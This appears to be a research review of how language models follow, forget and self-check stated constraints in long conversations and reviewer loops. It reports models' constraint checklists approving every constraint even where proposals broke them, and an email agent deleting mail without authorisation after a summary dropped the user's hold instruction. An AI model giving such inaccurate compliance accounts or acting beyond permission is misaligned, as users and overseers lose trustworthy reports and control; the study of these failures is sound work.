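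In every condition, the system prompt included instructions to track the hard constraints, refuse any change that would break one, and end each answer with a constraint checklist. The models were therefore reviewing their own work at every turn, even without checkpoints.

After each of turns 1 to 5, Kruthof asked the model to reproduce the objective, the constraints and the banned moves word for word. This was done in a copy of the conversation, so the restatement never became part of the real one. The brief was still in the context, and even the longest conversation filled only 6.3% of the model's context window. The test therefore shows whether a model can find and repeat the constraints when asked, but not whether it was using them when it wrote the proposal.

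A judge model scored how well the final proposal kept to the constraints. A 4 means the proposal respected all of them, a 3 means it stretched one or handled it ambiguously, and a 2 means it clearly violated one. Lower scores mean more violations. Kruthof says a model "knows but violates" when its last restatement of the constraints is at least 80% accurate and its proposal scores below 4.

### Accurate restatements, non-compliant proposals

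The final restatements were 97.3% accurate on average. The average was below 100% because an output limit cut off many of Gemini 3.1 Pro's restatements. With a higher limit, that model's accuracy was 100%. The table shows the share of pressure runs that counted as "knows but violates" under each of two judges.

| Model | Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | GPT-5.4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 42.1% |
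| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.8% | 68.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 95.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 98.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3% | 96.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93.4% | 96.1% |

Under the 80% threshold, a model could misstate only the constraint it broke and still pass. This seems to have been rare. When Claude Opus 4.6 regraded 304 of the restatements and accepted only exact ones, the number of "knows but violates" runs fell from 166 to 165.

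Because nearly every run passed the restatement test, these rates are essentially the shares of pressure runs that scored below 4. They also overstate the effect of pressure, because many proposals were non-compliant without it. With GPT-5.4 judging Claude Sonnet's proposals and Claude Opus judging the other models' proposals, the share scoring below 4 was 33.2% in the single-shot condition, 31.3% in the neutral condition and 53.2% under pressure. Extra turns alone did not raise the rate, but requests for improvement did.

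Non-compliance can rise early in a conversation. Kruthof had the Opus judge score every turn for two of the models. The share of non-compliant Gemini Flash-Lite proposals rose from 42.1% at turn 1 to 78.9% at turn 2, when the user first asked for something more novel and publishable, and reached 86.8% by turn 5. GPT-5.4's share never went above 21.1%.

Under pressure, models stretched or violated 25.7% of resource limits, such as budget ceilings, compared with 3.6% of prohibitions. The briefs contain only seven resource limits, so the 25.7% figure is imprecise.

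Kruthof doesn't claim to know why models break constraints that they can restate. They may prioritize the latest request over the brief, or try to make the proposal impressive. Kruthof argues that the first explanation can't be complete, because models given identical requests behaved so differently. That argument is weak, since some models may prioritize the latest request more than others do. The results do rule out the simplest form of forgetting, in which a model can no longer restate the constraint.

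### Why the rates depend on the judge

On a five-level scale, GPT-5.4 scored the same proposals an average of 0.535 points lower on adherence than Claude Opus did. Even a slightly stricter judge moves many proposals from "compliant" to "non-compliant", because 84.5% of the scores for pressure runs were either 3 or 4, and the cut-off for compliance lies between those two values.

The effect of pressure hardly depends on the judge. The mean adherence score fell from 3.77 to 3.45 with Claude Opus as judge and from 3.24 to 2.90 with GPT-5.4. For individual models, the two judges' estimates of the change differed by at most 0.18 points. We can be fairly confident that pressure lowers compliance, and that GPT-5.4 complied best of the seven models, since it had the lowest violation rate under both judges. We can't tell from the data which model was worst, or what percentage of its proposals broke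 a constraint.

The judges rated most of the departures as mild. With Claude Opus as judge, 91.1% of the "knows but violates" runs scored 3, meaning the constraint was stretched but not clearly violated. With GPT-5.4 as judge, about two thirds did. This result also depends on how strict the judge is. When Kruthof had GPT-5.4 re-score non-compliant pressure runs with a more sceptical prompt, it gave 87.0% of them a score below 3.

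### What human raters found

Four volunteers, one of them Kruthof, read 110 of the proposals without knowing which model or condition they came from. Three people labelled each constraint as satisfied, stretched or violated, and the median label counted. One proposal came from a run outside the final sample, which left 109.

The raters found at least one violation in 30 of the 109 proposals. If we treat a judge score of 2 or below as a report of a violation, the judge caught 5 of those 30 (16.7%) and falsely flagged 2 of the other 79 (2.5%).

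The judge still disagreed with human raters when asked about each constraint separately. On 486 constraints that both had checked one by one, the human raters marked 27 as violated. The judge marked 21 of these as satisfied and the other six as stretched. Kruthof suggests that part of the difference may be because the judge read the whole final message, including the checklist in which the model claimed to have complied, while the human raters saw the proposal without it. If so, a reviewer should not see a draft's claims of compliance.

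The human labels are not fully reliable either. For the same 55 proposals, one rater flagged 31 violations and another flagged 86. The raters also saw more outright violations than the judges' scores suggest. Of the 106 constraints they considered unsatisfied, they labelled 59 "violated" rather than "stretched". The judges' scores are therefore not good evidence that nearly all the departures were harmless.

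### Checkpoints as self-review

The checkpoints are closer than the restatement test to the self-review a user might request. After turns 2 and 4, the model had to reflect on its work and return to the brief within the same conversation. If departures happened because the model had lost track of the brief, the checkpoints should have removed most of them.

| Non-compliant despite correct restatement | Pressure | Pressure with checkpoints |
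|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.8% | 8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3% | 72.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93.4% | 92.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.7% | 86.8% |

GPT-5.4 judged Claude Sonnet in this comparison, and Claude Opus judged the rest. Qwen clearly improved, while Llama, Flash-Lite and Gemini Pro barely changed. The drops for the two GPT models were only three and six proposals. Claude Sonnet may have benefited more than the table shows, because an output limit cut off many of its final proposals. Among the complete ones, the rate fell from 26 out of 26 to 11 out of 20.

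Human raters found a violation in 15 of 41 pressure proposals (37%) and 10 of 28 checkpointed ones (36%). They judged a smaller share of individual constraints to be violated in the checkpointed proposals (9.3% compared with 14.7%), but these samples are small.

The checkpoints may have come too early. The second one came before turn 5, when the user asked the model to tighten the causal story and revise the protocol, so it couldn't catch violations introduced in that turn or later. A review of the final proposal might have caught more.

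Kruthof also tried an outside monitor on the four models with the most departures. GPT-5.4-mini checked the constraints after each of turns 1 to 5 and, if it found a clear violation, inserted a warning that named the constraint. The rate for Flash-Lite fell from 76.3% to 50.0%. Claude Sonnet, Llama and Qwen showed no detectable difference, although each model had only one run per brief.

### What the models' own checklists reported

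The final proposals ended with a last self-review, the constraint checklist. Kruthof compared these checklists with a judge's verdicts for the five commercial models, in both the pressure and the checkpointed runs. The judge considered 282 of 4,658 constraints stretched or violated. The models had listed 229 of the 282 in their checklists, and most of the other 53 were in proposals that the output limit had cut off. The models flagged none of the 229. They marked 223 as compliant, sometimes with a hedge, and gave no verdict on the other six.

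The models didn't flag any of the 4,052 satisfied constraints in their checklists either. They behaved exactly like a reviewer that passes everything.

Some of the 223 approvals may have been right, because the departures are a judge's opinion. Claude Opus re-judged 50 of them without seeing the first verdicts. It agreed that 6 were departures, rejected 19 and called 25 unclear, often because the proposal included a claim to meet a limit but not enough detail to check it. But human raters found violations in 25 of the 69 pressure and checkpointed proposals they read, so at least some of the checklists were very likely wrong.

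The measles brief shows how such a checklist can go wrong. In its first proposal, Gemini Flash-Lite set the minimum population at 1,000 residents instead of 10,000. Every later checklist repeated the lower number, and the final one marked the constraint as met. After turn 5, when asked for the original wording, the model correctly gave 10,000. (After turns 2 and 4, its restatement had also said 1,000.)

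The checklist was accurate in that the proposal did exclude counties with fewer than 1,000 residents, but the model had checked the proposal against its own faulty copy of the constraint. It needed to copy the number from the brief again, and even that would have failed on two of the five occasions when Kruthof asked for a restatement. Comparing the proposal with the faulty copy more carefully wouldn't have helped.

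The system prompt told the models to refuse changes that would break a constraint, but in the 282 cases where a proposal departed from one, the final message disclosed the departure only twice.

### Reasoning before the answer

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which gives them a chance to list the constraints and check a draft against them. In the 2025 experiments, writing out these steps often didn't help the models follow the constraints.

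Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, asked models either to answer directly or to think step by step about the constraints first. Thinking first lowered compliance for 13 of 14 models on IFEval and for every model on ComplexBench, a set of 1,150 instructions in which some constraints depend on others.

They then added a self-review. The model received the instruction, its earlier reasoning and its answer, and gave a single yes-or-no verdict on whether the answer met every constraint. If the verdict was no, it revised the answer. The table shows the percentage of constraints met by five of the models.

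| Model | IFEval: direct | IFEval: reasoning first | IFEval: reasoning and review | ComplexBench: direct | ComplexBench: reasoning first | ComplexBench: reasoning and review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6 | 90.2 | 92.1 | 69.8 | 67.0 | 67.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.2 | 84.3 | 88.3 | 71.2 | 71.1 | 65.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.6 | 77.3 | 84.3 | 66.8 | 60.2 | 61.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.2 | 59.0 | 65.1 | 55.8 | 54.9 | 49.1 |
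| Llama-3.2-1B | 49.0 | 40.7 | 34.9 | 36.0 | 26.0 | 23.7 |

Li and colleagues report that, compared with reasoning first, the review improved IFEval scores for 11 of 14 models and lowered ComplexBench scores for 10 of 14. Reasoning first had usually lowered scores already, however. Compared with answering directly, the review raised the IFEval score for seven of the 13 models in their results table and lowered it for six. On ComplexBench, all five models above scored highest when they answered directly.

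The losses were much smaller for models that developers had trained to reason. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.2% on IFEval with its own thinking mode and 90.6% without it. DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.3%, and the related DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason by default, scored 85.2%. These pairs don't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the training differed in other ways too.

The scoring may also exaggerate some of the losses. In one example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to write an Italian haiku without commas. The haiku contains none, which would satisfy a user who sees only the haiku. Li and colleagues still count the constraint as broken because the reasoning before it contains commas. They don't report how often this happened.

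In another example, Claude did list a constraint and then break it. The prompt asked for a hotel advertisement without commas and required the model to repeat the request before answering. In its reasoning, Claude noted that it should avoid commas, but it then repeated the request in full, including a sentence that contained a comma. The version without reasoning left that sentence out and passed. Repeating the request in full conflicts with avoiding commas, and Claude would have caught the violation if it had searched the finished text for commas.

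Reasoning helped when Claude used it to work out what a constraint would mean for the text. In one case, Claude was asked to end a cover letter with an exact phrase containing a phone number. It reasoned that no sign-off or name could follow and ended the letter on the last digit, but without reasoning it added a full stop and failed.

Li and colleagues looked for a cause in the models' attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token (a word or part of a word) contributes to the next one. They averaged the weights on the tokens that state the constraints while the model was writing its answer:

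attention drop = average weight when answering directly − average weight after reasoning

Attention to the constraints usually dropped, and it dropped more where reasoning had reduced compliance. This fits the idea that reasoning draws the model away from the constraints, but there are other possible explanations. Attention weights add up to 1, so any extra text leaves less for the prompt. The reasoning may also repeat the constraints, in which case the model could be attending to that copy instead. The layer-by-layer comparisons come from two very small models, with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters.

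Results for newer models are more mixed. The BAAI FlagEval Team (2025) tested models including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini on newly collected problems in *FlagEval Findings Report*. Reasoning made only Claude Sonnet 4 and the DeepSeek series worse at following checkable instructions, though more of the reasoning models had trouble in multi-turn conversations. When Gemini 3 Pro came out, it solved most of the text problems in a preliminary trial.

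The FlagEval team also found that every reasoning model it examined sometimes gave an answer that differed from the conclusion of its own reasoning. A model could therefore check a constraint correctly in its reasoning and still break it in its answer. However, the finding is not specific to constraints, and it relies on GPT-4.1-mini to interpret the reasoning.

### Listing a constraint and testing the text

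Much of the reasoning in these experiments may not have involved checking. The UTU Team (2025), in *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models*, found that models asked to reason about complex instructions often just paraphrased them, and that this helped little or made the results worse. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Light-IF*, describe the same habit in reasoning models and call it "lazy reasoning".

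One example is a request, translated from Chinese, for a ten-sentence article about city sounds at night. The third word of the fourth sentence had to be "light" or "lights". Qwen3-32B's reasoning restated the requirements and included a plan to reread the whole article at the end to check that nothing had been missed. But the reasoning ended with "Now, write the article," and contained no draft to reread.

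Light-IF-32B, which Wang and colleagues trained to check its work, drafted the fourth sentence in its reasoning. It planned to use "under the neon lights", counted the words and found the third was "neon". It then rewrote the sentence to begin "Under neon lights", counted again and moved on.

Both models listed the constraint correctly, so both would have passed a restatement test. Only Light-IF compared the constraint with actual words and recorded a result that could have been negative. DriftBench's checklists covered a finished proposal, but writing "Yes" beside a budget limit without adding up the costs is hardly more of a test than Qwen's promise to reread.

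Wang and colleagues trained this habit in stages. They rewarded long responses that met enough constraints and penalised those that didn't, then selected about 2,000 examples with good checking for further training. In the final stage, the model earned a partial reward for each constraint it met and an extra point for meeting all of them. The resulting 32-billion-parameter model outperformed the much larger DeepSeek-R1 on instruction-following benchmarks. The UTU Team also rewarded compliance and reported a gain of 11.74% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which brought it close to an 8-billion-parameter one.

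These gains show that training can improve compliance, but we can't determine from overall scores how much of the improvement came from self-checking. Training rewarded compliant answers, so the models may also have become better at writing compliant text on the first attempt.

More reasoning does not necessarily mean more checking. Wang and colleagues found that compliance rose with response length during training, but their reward favoured long compliant responses, so some correlation was inevitable. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained on long reasoning were often worse at following instructions added to mathematics problems, especially as their output grew longer. Li and colleagues found no meaningful relation between reasoning length and compliance.

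Programs checked many of the constraints in this training. Wang and colleagues used only constraints that code could verify, while the UTU Team used code to check counts, keywords and formats and a judge model to check style. *Instructions are all you need* (2025) tested a trained reward model that judged every constraint without code, and the results indicated that explicit rules were crucial for validating hard constraints reliably.

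## How context length and the number of constraints affect the reviewer

People often say that language models lose track of instructions in a long context, and the effect on a reviewer may depend on how the context became long. For example, a user might ban hashtags in the first message of a conversation and ask the model to review a post forty messages later.

- The ban is now far from the post. The reviewer may give an old instruction less weight than recent text.
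- The post may itself be long, which gives the reviewer more text to search. One hashtag near the end of a 3,000-word article is easy to pass over.
- Unrelated material, such as search results or program output, may fill the context. The reviewer may compare the post with the wrong passage.
- The ban may be one of thirty constraints. The reviewer may skip some of them or check each one less carefully.

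Context length, the distance between a constraint and the output under review, the amount of unrelated material, and the number of constraints usually increase together. Comparing short sessions with long ones therefore can't show which of the four caused the reviewer to miss more violations.

### Tests in which a model reviews

A clean test would keep the draft and its violation the same and change only one of the four. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) comes close to this test for unrelated material, though with a different kind of error. In that study, Gemini 2.5 Flash was given 300 answers that other models had written from retrieved passages. People had marked the errors in 250 of them.

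| What the judge saw beside the answer | Errors found | False alarms per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| No passages | 60.7% | 12.4 |
| The passages for a different question | 76.1% | 20.9 |
| The right passages | 92.3% | 7.5 |

Mixing the relevant passages with two, five or ten irrelevant documents lowered the share of errors found by only 2 to 5 percentage points. Leaving the passages out lowered it far more. The percentages are somewhat uncertain because a small model decided whether each complaint matched a marked error. Ten extra documents are also a mild test compared with a working session of 100,000 tokens.

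In another of Kumar and colleagues' datasets, which contained summaries of long documents, giving the judge the source raised its balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700. They suspect that the judge couldn't use a source that long, but they didn't test this by shortening the documents.

The evidence on how the length of the reviewed text affects the reviewer is mixed. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared judge models' verdicts with expert judgments on research reports, surveys, stories and other outputs averaging about 9,250 tokens. The best of 32 combinations of model and setup agreed with the experts 67.4% of the time, and the average was 56.4%.

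Chen and colleagues sorted the items in each of their six datasets into four groups by length and tested four strong judges on them. Accuracy generally fell with length on three datasets, peaked in the second-shortest group on a fourth, and didn't decline consistently on the other two. Longer outputs may have answered harder questions, so length may not explain even the three declines.

In one of their cases, a user asked how to simulate an electric field when a molecule's orientation is uncertain. The answer ran to about 12,000 tokens but spent only a few sentences on the uncertain orientation. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. A reviewer could similarly overlook a missing required section because the text around it looks thorough.

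Some judges fail on long inputs simply because the input doesn't fit in their context window. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) compares judges on LongRewardBench, where a judge reads a context of up to 64,000 tokens and picks the better of two responses. Two judges with 32,000-token context windows scored 0% on the longest items, which didn't fit. On the items they could answer, they were right 73.8% and 70.4% of the time. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026), judges of code were also less accurate when a prompt exceeded their context window and the researchers had to cut it. If the cut removes a constraint, such as a ban on hashtags, the reviewer can't enforce it.

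DeltaBench, the benchmark in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025), asks models to critique long reasoning traces. The errors in it are reasoning mistakes, like the plot holes that models missed in long stories. Neither DeltaBench nor the tests above measure how often a reviewer catches violations of explicit constraints. Reasoning mistakes and plot holes are probably harder to find than a banned word, so a reviewer might do well on precise constraints at lengths where it does badly on these tests.

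### Indirect evidence from reading and writing

Two well-known phrases about long contexts come from tests of reading. "Lost in the middle" refers to the finding that models retrieve a fact more reliably when it is near the start or end of a long input than in the middle. "Context rot" is an informal name for models getting worse as inputs grow, even if the task stays the same.

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tries to isolate the effect of length. One version of the test put filler between the evidence and the question, and another put it before both, so that they stayed next to each other. The filler was either essays or whitespace, which contains nothing that could mislead a model. The paper reports that performance still fell as length increased. The whitespace results come from two small models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral 7B, and stronger models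 may be less affected.

These findings may not carry over to review, because comparing a draft with a rule is a different task from answering a question from a passage. If they do, a reviewer would be more likely to miss a constraint added halfway through a conversation than one in the first message. It might also do worse in a long session, even when it can still repeat every constraint.

For writing, the best evidence comes from SEQUOR, the benchmark of long conversations whose judges were very accurate on deliberate violations. It contains 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each. Canaverde and colleagues tested 11 models and counted a reply as successful if it met every constraint then in force. The judge received each reply separately, so the growing conversation made the writer's task harder but not the judge's.

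With one constraint from the first turn, average accuracy fell by 26% between turn 1 and turn 50. It fell by 38% with three constraints from the first turn, and by 63% when the three were added one at a time. The 63% drop partly reflects the increase from one constraint to three. Adding constraints one at a time still seems to be harder in itself, because once the third had been added, accuracy dropped below the level with all three from the start. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost at most 12% with a single constraint but 40% when constraints accumulated.

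In another set of conversations, a new constraint replaced the old one every five or ten turns. After each replacement, average accuracy returned to its level at turn 1, even at turn 41. So a long conversation doesn't by itself stop a model from following a constraint. The age of the constraint seems to matter more, perhaps because the constraint is further away or because the model copies earlier replies that broke it. In some cases the constraint may no longer have been in the model's input, because Canaverde and colleagues dropped the oldest turns when a conversation outgrew the context window.

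If distance is the cause, a reviewer in the same session faces it too. If the cause is the model copying its earlier replies, a review in a fresh session should avoid the problem, provided the reviewer is given the constraints.

### When a summary leaves out the constraint

When a session approaches the limit of the context window, many systems have a model summarise it, and the summary replaces the history. Developers call this compaction. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how it affects side constraints, which are instructions about how to carry out a task that stay in force for the rest of the session.

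The first experiment used an agent based on the open model gpt-oss-120b, which could list, read and delete emails. The user asked it to suggest deletions and added, "don't act until I tell you to." The agent obeyed in all 100 sessions until the history passed 100,000 tokens and was compacted. The user then sent a message such as "continue", which didn't authorise any deletion, and the agent deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions.

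Only 25 of the 100 summaries kept the constraint. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions without the constraint (37%) and in 2 of the 25 with it (8%).

The main experiment used 15 constraints. Some limited the agent's actions or what it could reveal, and others concerned its methods, preferences or the form of its output. Wang and colleagues inserted each constraint into 150 histories of about 100,000 tokens, 50 each from ordinary chats, an agent using tools, and a research agent. A judge model checked whether the summary still contained the constraint. The researchers also asked a model to choose between two options, one of which broke the constraint, so random choices would comply half the time.

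On average, the compaction methods kept 17% of the constraints. The averages in the table are lower, probably because they leave out the proprietary GPT-5.4-mini.

| | Chats | Tool-using agent | Research agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| User messages per history | 257 | 9 | 1 |
| Constraint present in the summary | 1.1% | 11.6% | 5.4% |
| Compliance, summary only | 53.9% | 54.4% | 53.7% |
| Compliance, constraint placed just before the question | 94.4% | 98.4% | 96.0% |

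Results varied widely between models and prompts. For the tool-using agent, gpt-oss-120b kept 36.3% of the constraints with Pi's summary prompt and 18.5% with one from Anthropic, while Qwen3-30B kept 2.1% with Anthropic's prompt. GPT-5.4-mini, tested on histories of 220,000 tokens, kept from 6.7% to 98%, depending on the setting. Two methods don't write a summary: one keeps only the last five turns, and the other deletes less informative tokens. Both kept almost none of the constraints.

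The summaries tend to lose constraints because the prompts used to generate them emphasize continuing the task, so the model records the goal, the current state and the next steps. A constraint such as "Don't delete anything yet" fits none of these categories, so it can be missing from a summary that looks complete.

Longer histories made the loss worse. With histories of 10,000 tokens, the best methods kept about 90% of the constraints for the tool-using agent, and this share fell steadily as the histories grew to 100,000 tokens. The summaries stayed about the same length, so the additional material left less room for each constraint.

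Constraints near the end of the history were usually retained more often, although not for the tool-using agent. This differs from the "lost in the middle" pattern, in which the start is also favoured. Wang and colleagues think this is because the instruction to summarise comes last, so late constraints are closest to it. For the tool-using agent and gpt-oss-120b with Anthropic's prompt, labelling a constraint "an important constraint" raised retention from 9.1% to 22.0%.

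The constraints in this experiment were artificial, but real ones disappeared too. Wang and colleagues collected 126 constraints that developers had written in GitHub issues, and no method kept more than 28.6% of them. Keeping only the last five turns preserved 17.5%, a better result than with the artificial constraints, because the coding agents had sometimes repeated a constraint while they worked.

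A reviewer that has only the summary can't check a constraint that the summary leaves out. Reviewing constraint by constraint would not help, since the model would list the constraints in the summary, check each one correctly and approve the draft, without reporting that any were missing. This failure differs from the one in DriftBench, where the constraints remained in the context and the models still broke them.

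A reviewer that can't see the constraints may also introduce new violations. For example, it might suggest adding hashtags when the prompt bans them. Kumar and colleagues gave a judge 300 responses to IFEval prompts, along with the user's requests stripped of every requirement on format, length and wording. The models that had written the responses then revised them using the judge's comments. The revisions broke 66 constraints and fixed 28, lowering the share of constraints met by 8.0 percentage points.

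### Many constraints at once

Even in a short prompt, a model can miss constraints when there are many of them. Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, asked 20 models to write a business report that included between 10 and 500 specified words. When given 500 words, the best model included 68% of them. The two strongest models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, included nearly all the words when given up to 150 or more, then declined, while weaker models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku got worse almost immediately.

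The models also left out words late in the list more often than early ones. This bias was largest when the list had about 150 to 200 words and faded beyond 300, when the models left out words throughout the list. A reviewer might also favour the early items in a long list, but the experiment tested only writing.

These results are already out of date. In the blog post *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems, reports rerunning the test with models from 2026. Some of them included all 500 words, so Arize extended the list. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words at almost every length up to 5,000. Claude Opus 4.7 included only about half at 5,000, and DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words at about 750.

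Including a given word is one of the easiest constraints, though, and including 99% of 5,000 words still leaves out 50. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* tests a more varied mixture, combining up to 12 of its 36 constraint types, such as an exact number of paragraphs, a ban on digits or sentences in alphabetical order. GPT-5.5 was the best of the 15 models, but with seven constraints it met all of them less than half the time. Twelve of the models had already fallen below half by three constraints.

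Two things happen as constraints are added. First, each constraint becomes harder to meet. Averaged over the models, the pass rate for a single constraint among k is about

72.0% × 0.922^(k − 1)

which gives 72% for one constraint and 41% for eight. Constraints on structure, such as sentence counts, lose about twice as much per added constraint as those on words. Second, the chances of failure add up, so with eight constraints only 5.7% of responses met them all.

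The study found that failures within a response are almost independent. The correlation between failures on two constraints averaged 0.067, where 0 means no relation and 1 means they always fail together. Most exceptions had an obvious cause, such as a wrong number of sentences breaking two rules about sentences. An earlier version of the study, with 14 models and 30 constraints, found a lower average of 0.017.

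Multiplying the pooled pass rates underestimates how often responses meet every constraint. If eight constraints were independent and each had a 41% pass rate, less than 0.1% of responses (0.41⁸) would meet all eight. The observed rate was 5.7%, probably because a few strong models produced most of the successes. Some failures had little to do with losing track of constraints. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 refused about half of the solvable prompts they failed, and other models ran out of room for their answers.

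The researchers also had three models check and revise their own responses. The share of fully compliant responses didn't change for Claude 4.7 Opus, but it rose by 3.7 points for GPT-5.5 and by 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the least reliable of the three. These figures measure detection and repair together, so they don't show how many violations the models noticed.

In the closest evidence on reviewers, some judges did worse when checking a whole list of constraints at once than when checking one at a time, while two reasoning models did slightly better with the whole list. Those tests didn't lengthen the list step by step, so they don't show at what length a current reviewer would start to miss violations.

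### How small error rates add up

A reviewer will approve more bad drafts as the list of constraints grows, even if it judges the fiftieth constraint as well as the first. The table extends the earlier ten-constraint example to lists of different lengths. It again assumes independent errors, but its invented values are more optimistic. The writer meets each constraint 97% of the time, and the reviewer has a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 2%.

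| Constraints | Drafts with a violation | Cleared drafts with a violation | Compliant drafts wrongly sent back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14% | 3% | 10% |
| 10 | 26% | 6% | 18% |
| 20 | 46% | 12% | 33% |
| 50 | 78% | 27% | 64% |

The review removes many bad drafts at every length. But with 50 constraints, more than a quarter of the approved drafts still break at least one, and the reviewer flags most of the compliant drafts. If every flagged draft is rewritten, a long list of constraints will lead to many unnecessary rewrites, which could make good text worse.

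These figures assume that the reviewer's detection rate stays at 80%. If it fell to 60% on a list of 20 constraints, 22% of the cleared drafts would contain a violation instead of 12%.

By the same arithmetic, a writer working without review would have to meet each of 20 constraints with probability 0.9^(1/20), or about 99.5%, for 90% of drafts to meet all 20.

### Repeating the constraints beside the draft

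One remedy is to copy the constraints next to the draft when the review begins. This removes the distance between them and makes unrelated material easier for the reviewer to ignore. It also restores any constraint that a summary has dropped, as long as the copy comes from the original messages.

Related experiments suggest that repeating the constraints just before the review would help. When Wang and colleagues repeated the user's instruction in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with unauthorised deletions fell from 30 to 13. In their two-option test, placing a constraint just before the question brought compliance to between 94% and 98%. Choosing between a compliant and a non-compliant option is somewhat like reviewing, but the options were short and the model didn't have to search a draft for the violation.

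The reviewer may not need much of the original context. Kumar and colleagues gave their judge only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the source. It found 90.8% of the errors, compared with 92.7% when it had the whole source. It also raised slightly more false alarms with the shorter context.

Whether a model or a program makes the copy may matter. Kumar and colleagues also had the judge restate the source in its own words before judging, and accuracy fell from 0.700 to 0.665, although most of the restatements were faithful. Accuracy was even lower in a control where the judge restated its grading instructions, so the extra text may have caused the drop. In DriftBench, a model carried a wrong population limit from one checklist to the next. A program that copies the user's exact words would avoid both problems.

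In long sessions, a person or a model still has to find the constraints. Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read every user message and save any side constraints in a separate list. The list contained 90.3% to 95.1% of them, and attaching it to the summary raised compliance from about 54% to between 93.4% and 96.3%. Prompting the summarising model to look out for constraints was less effective, and retention in the chats stayed below 40%.

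None of these experiments gave a reviewer the same non-compliant draft with and without the constraints beside it. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues came closest by giving the reviewer a question written for each conversation, but that reviewer also had less text to read. Even when the constraints are repeated, two of the four problems remain, because the reviewer still has to search the whole draft and check every item on the list.

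## Whether review leads to compliant text, with and without outside checks

Finding a violation is only useful if the final text no longer contains it. In most loops the model that wrote the draft also rewrites it, and a rewrite can affect each constraint in four ways:

| | Met after the rewrite | Broken after the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| **Broken before** | Violation fixed | Violation kept |
| **Met before** | Nothing changed | Met constraint broken |

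False alarms can lead the model to break constraints that the draft had met. Suppose a post must name a sponsor and stay within 100 words, and the draft has 95. If the reviewer miscounts the draft as 110 words, the model may cut the sentence that names the sponsor.

Correcting a real violation can also break another constraint. *Divide-Verify-Refine* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which a text about music had to contain fewer than five sentences and at least three placeholders in square brackets. The draft had six sentences and four placeholders. Deleting the last two sentences would have fixed the length but left only one placeholder. The model instead deleted the last sentence and joined the two before it, which left four sentences and three placeholders.

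We can estimate how much this matters with the earlier example, where the drafts break 80 of 1,000 constraints and the reviewer catches 48 of these violations but raises 46 false alarms. Suppose (these numbers are also invented) that the model repairs three quarters of the caught violations and breaks a constraint in response to half of the false alarms. It then fixes 36 constraints and breaks 23, a net gain of 13.

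More generally, if P is the reviewer's precision, r the chance that a repair succeeds and b the chance that a false alarm causes a new violation, the loop helps when

P × r > (1 − P) × b

With r = 0.75 and b = 0.5, precision has to be above 40%. The reviewer in the example has 51%.

This calculation leaves out the unflagged constraints that rewriting can break. If the 1,000 constraints belong to 100 drafts with ten each, the reviewer sends back about 63 drafts, which contain about 515 constraints that are met and unflagged. If rewriting breaks 2% of those, the net gain shrinks from 13 to about 3. At 3%, the loop breaks more constraints than it fixes.

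Keeping earlier versions is one safeguard against revisions that make the text worse. Madaan and colleagues noticed that when Self-Refine generated acronyms, a new version could improve in one respect and get worse in another. They had the model score each version on several aspects and kept the one with the highest score. For explicit constraints, this works only if violations lower the score.

### When the model supplies its own verdicts

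Wrong approvals end a self-review loop too early. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) gives a good idea of how many wrong approvals to expect from a 2024 model. Its benchmark, ManyIFEval, adds between one and ten non-conflicting constraints to each of 216 writing tasks from IFEval, and programs check whether each response meets them. With ten constraints, o3-mini at high reasoning effort met all of them in 78% of its responses, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 48%, GPT-4o in 21% and Llama-3.1-8B in 2%.

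Harada and colleagues also asked GPT-4o for verdicts and compared them with the programs' results:

| Constraints per prompt | Fully compliant according to the programs | Fully compliant according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57.4% | 81.5% |
| 10 | 21.3% | 65.7% |

The programs' figures match GPT-4o's own scores on the benchmark, so GPT-4o seems to have been judging its own responses. With ten constraints, 78.7% of the responses broke at least one, but GPT-4o rejected only 34.3% of the responses. It therefore caught at most 44% of the noncompliant responses, and at least two thirds of the responses it approved broke a constraint. A loop that stopped when GPT-4o approved a response would have left most of the noncompliant ones unchanged.

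The same team's earlier manuscript, *Curse of Instructions*, reported gains from iterative self-refinement. The published paper doesn't include that experiment, so the reported gains are weak evidence for self-review.

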